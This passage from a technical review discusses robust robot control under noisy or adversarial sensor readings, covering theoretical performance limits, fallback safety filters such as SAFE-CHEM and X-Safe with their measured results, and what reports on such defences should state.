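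Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a general limit of this kind. Their bound for a single decision, with rewards between 0 and 1, depends on two numbers. One is q, the average reward of the best fixed action, which the robot could take with its sensors switched off. The other is I, the information in bits that the sensor provides about the state. No policy can then have an average reward above the largest p for which

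p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ I

If a fixed action succeeds half the time and the sensor provides 0.1 bits of information, no policy can succeed more than about 68% of the time. This limit holds for any network size and training method. It is higher if the sensor provides more information or a fixed action succeeds more often.

In one simulation, a robot had to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. With a sensor that measured distance along five rays, the upper limit on any policy's success rate was 0.79, with 95% confidence. A network with a 50-ray sensor reached about 0.86, which proves that the 50-ray sensor is better for the task. Similarly, a network whose sensor had a range of 1.5 metres did better than any policy could with a range of 0.9 metres.

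For longer tasks, Majumdar and colleagues compute the limit backwards from the last step. The computation has to consider every sequence of actions, so it is practical only for short tasks with few actions. It also requires a known model of the sensor's errors.

The theory covers random errors, not an attacker, but an attacker who follows a fixed strategy in effect gives the robot a worse sensor. The upper limit on return for that sensor also applies to the worst-case return of every policy. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching a family of sensor models for the one with the lowest limit, but leave this to future work. If such a limit were below what the operator needs, the engineer would have to change the sensors, because no policy could meet that need.

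### Adapting to the attack

A robot could adjust its assumed limit on attack size to the attack it observes, instead of always preparing for the largest possible one. Everett and colleagues suggest this for unknown attackers and for noise that changes over time, but they leave open how to do it without losing the guarantee.

Sensor readings can reveal a large attack but cannot rule one out. If a pedestrian is standing still and two distance readings are 1.0 and 1.7 metres, at least one is wrong by 0.35 metres or more, so an assumed error limit of 0.3 metres is too small. Ten identical readings of 1.0 metre do not show that the error is small, because the attacker may be adding the same error each time. The robot can therefore raise its limit from its readings without losing the guarantee, but lowering it requires other evidence, such as a trusted second sensor.

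Lowering the limit after a quiet period might still improve average performance. But an attacker who knows this rule could wait until the limit is low and then attack, so the rule needs testing against attackers who do this.

The set of possible states can also be used to detect a wrong assumption. If a new reading is inconsistent with every state in the set, the assumed limit or the motion model is wrong. The software of Venkatesh and colleagues then acts as if the reading were correct. This never happened in the runs they logged, but on a real robot the software would be relying on the sensor just when there was evidence against it.

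### Using a fallback only when it is needed

A robot can also follow its ordinary policy and switch to a more cautious rule only when the certificate guarantees too little value. In the example, the robot could go on if the guaranteed value of doing so is at least 0.3, and otherwise take the max-min action. With an assumed limit of 0.2 metres, the guaranteed value of going on is 0.40, so the robot goes on. Compared with the max-min action, this gains 0.15 when the sensor is right but lowers the guaranteed value from 0.53 to 0.40. With a limit of 0.3 metres, the guaranteed value of going on is only 0.20, so the robot turns.

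Venkatesh and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a different switch. The robot would use the max-min rule only if many states were still possible or if the two best actions had similar Q-values at the reported state. Comparing Q-values offers little protection, because the attacker can choose a false reading at which the wrong action looks clearly better. A bound over the whole set of possible states doesn't have this weakness.

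*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested a switch for a laboratory robot that handles vials and beakers. Several networks each propose a command, and the robot executes the average. If the networks disagree strongly about several parts of the command for most of a short period, a rule-based controller takes over. The threshold for strong disagreement is a percentile of the disagreement in successful runs. The table gives success rates in simulation for ten networks, from three sets of 100 episodes.

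| Task | No switch | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Pick and place | 69.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 55.0% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.0% |

The switch increased success at every threshold, but the best threshold depended on the task. A low threshold, which triggers the switch more often, was best for inserting vials and worst for lifting. The switch did not reduce dropped or tipped vials in the insertion task. Sometimes it triggered at a bad moment, and the rule-based controller then knocked the object over. At other times a vial was slightly out of place but the networks agreed, so the switch did not trigger.

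Jones and colleagues did not test attacks, and disagreement between networks is not guaranteed to reveal one, because an attacker may find an observation that misleads all the networks in the same way. Their tables also omit the success rate of the rule-based controller alone, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from switching at the right time and how much from using a more reliable controller.

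The choice of fallback can matter as much as the choice of threshold. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a robot arm from hitting itself or nearby objects. The filter samples arm positions close to the current one, checks them for collisions in a simulator, and finds a region that is almost entirely free of collisions. If the policy's movement would take the arm outside that region, the filter shortens it. If the filter cannot find a good enough region in time, a fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the best region found so far.

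In a simulated task in a cluttered bin, the policy alone succeeded in 73.3% of episodes but was in collision for 31% of the time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66.4% and was in collision for at most 0.04% of the steps. RAIL, an earlier filter, lowered success to 53.2%. X-Safe's fallback was active on only 4% of the steps, but replacing it with a fallback that just stopped the arm lowered success from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

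The share of commands that a filter changes is a poor guide to how much it reduces task success. X-Safe changed commands on 54% of the steps and RAIL on 22.5%, yet X-Safe reduced success by only about a third as much as RAIL did. Most of X-Safe's changes only slow the arm down near obstacles.

On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the policy hit something in all 25 runs and completed the task in 13 of them. With X-Safe, it had no collisions in 25 runs and completed the task in 11. The drop from 13 completions to 11 could easily be chance. The drop in collisions is clear, although zero in 25 runs is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 11%. Successful runs took an average of 97 seconds with X-Safe and 54 seconds without it. Most of the failures with X-Safe were loops in which the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it away again.

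X-Safe assumes that the robot knows where the obstacles are, so these results show how much performance is lost by avoiding collisions, but not whether the robot is protected against false positions. Beaudin and colleagues enlarged the obstacle by 2 millimetres to allow for camera error. An engineer could also enlarge it by the attack limit, but would then have to measure the performance loss again.

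A robot can sometimes avoid a risky movement without stopping. In *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) review planners that prepare several distinct routes in parallel, or that favour positions with open space ahead so that the robot detours instead of freezing. They also note that the performance of hybrid systems depends on how well the learned and conventional parts work together, as the loops in the X-Safe runs illustrate.

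### States unlike the training data

A cautious robot can reach situations that were rare in its network's training. Everett and colleagues say this partly explains why reward falls at large limits. Beaudin and colleagues attribute part of the loss with X-Safe to a similar effect, because the filter changes which states the arm visits.

Beaudin and colleagues recommend training the policy with the defence switched on, but have not yet done so. Venkatesh and colleagues found mixed results with this approach. On the 5 × 5 grid, building the max-min rule into the Q-value updates improved the robot's worst result in 65% of the training runs. On the continuous grid, it had no measurable benefit in five runs. In cartpole, ordinary networks using the max-min rule scored 500 under both random noise and a random search for harmful readings, while networks trained further with the rule averaged 484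 and 459 respectively. Additional training can therefore make a good network worse, so the engineer should compare the retrained network with the original under the same rule.

### What a report should state

Separate results for each part of the system allow a reader to see what protection the robot has and what it costs.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The perturbation set, the attacker's real limit and the reason for it, the assumed limit, and any assumed accuracy of Q-values, motion models or state estimates |
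| Clean results | Success, collisions and completion time, with and without the defence, in the same episodes |
| Attacked results | The lowest result, every attack tried, and what each attacker knew about the defence |
| Certified results | The quantity with a proven bound, the period and starting states it covers, and the confidence level |
| Share of runs certified | The share of runs in which every step had a certificate, with and without an attack |
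| Fallback use | The share of steps on which the defence changed the command, the share on which the fallback was active, and the outcome of those runs |
| Time per decision | The average and the slowest time on the robot's own computer |
| Choice of setting | Results for several assumed limits, including those that performed badly |

Averages alone can mislead. On the 5 × 5 grid, one network averaged −15 points without an attack but had a median of 7, because a few training runs went very badly. In the pedestrian simulation, the standard deviation of CARRL's decision times was nearly as large as their average, so some decisions took much longer than average, and a robot with a fixed control cycle has to allow for the slowest.

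If an engineer tries ten assumed limits and reports the best result from those same tests, part of the advantage is probably luck. The engineer can avoid this by choosing the limit on one set of episodes and measuring the loss in performance on another. Using the same starting conditions with and without the defence makes the comparison more precise, because the engineer can count the episodes that the robot completed only with the defence and those it completed only without it.
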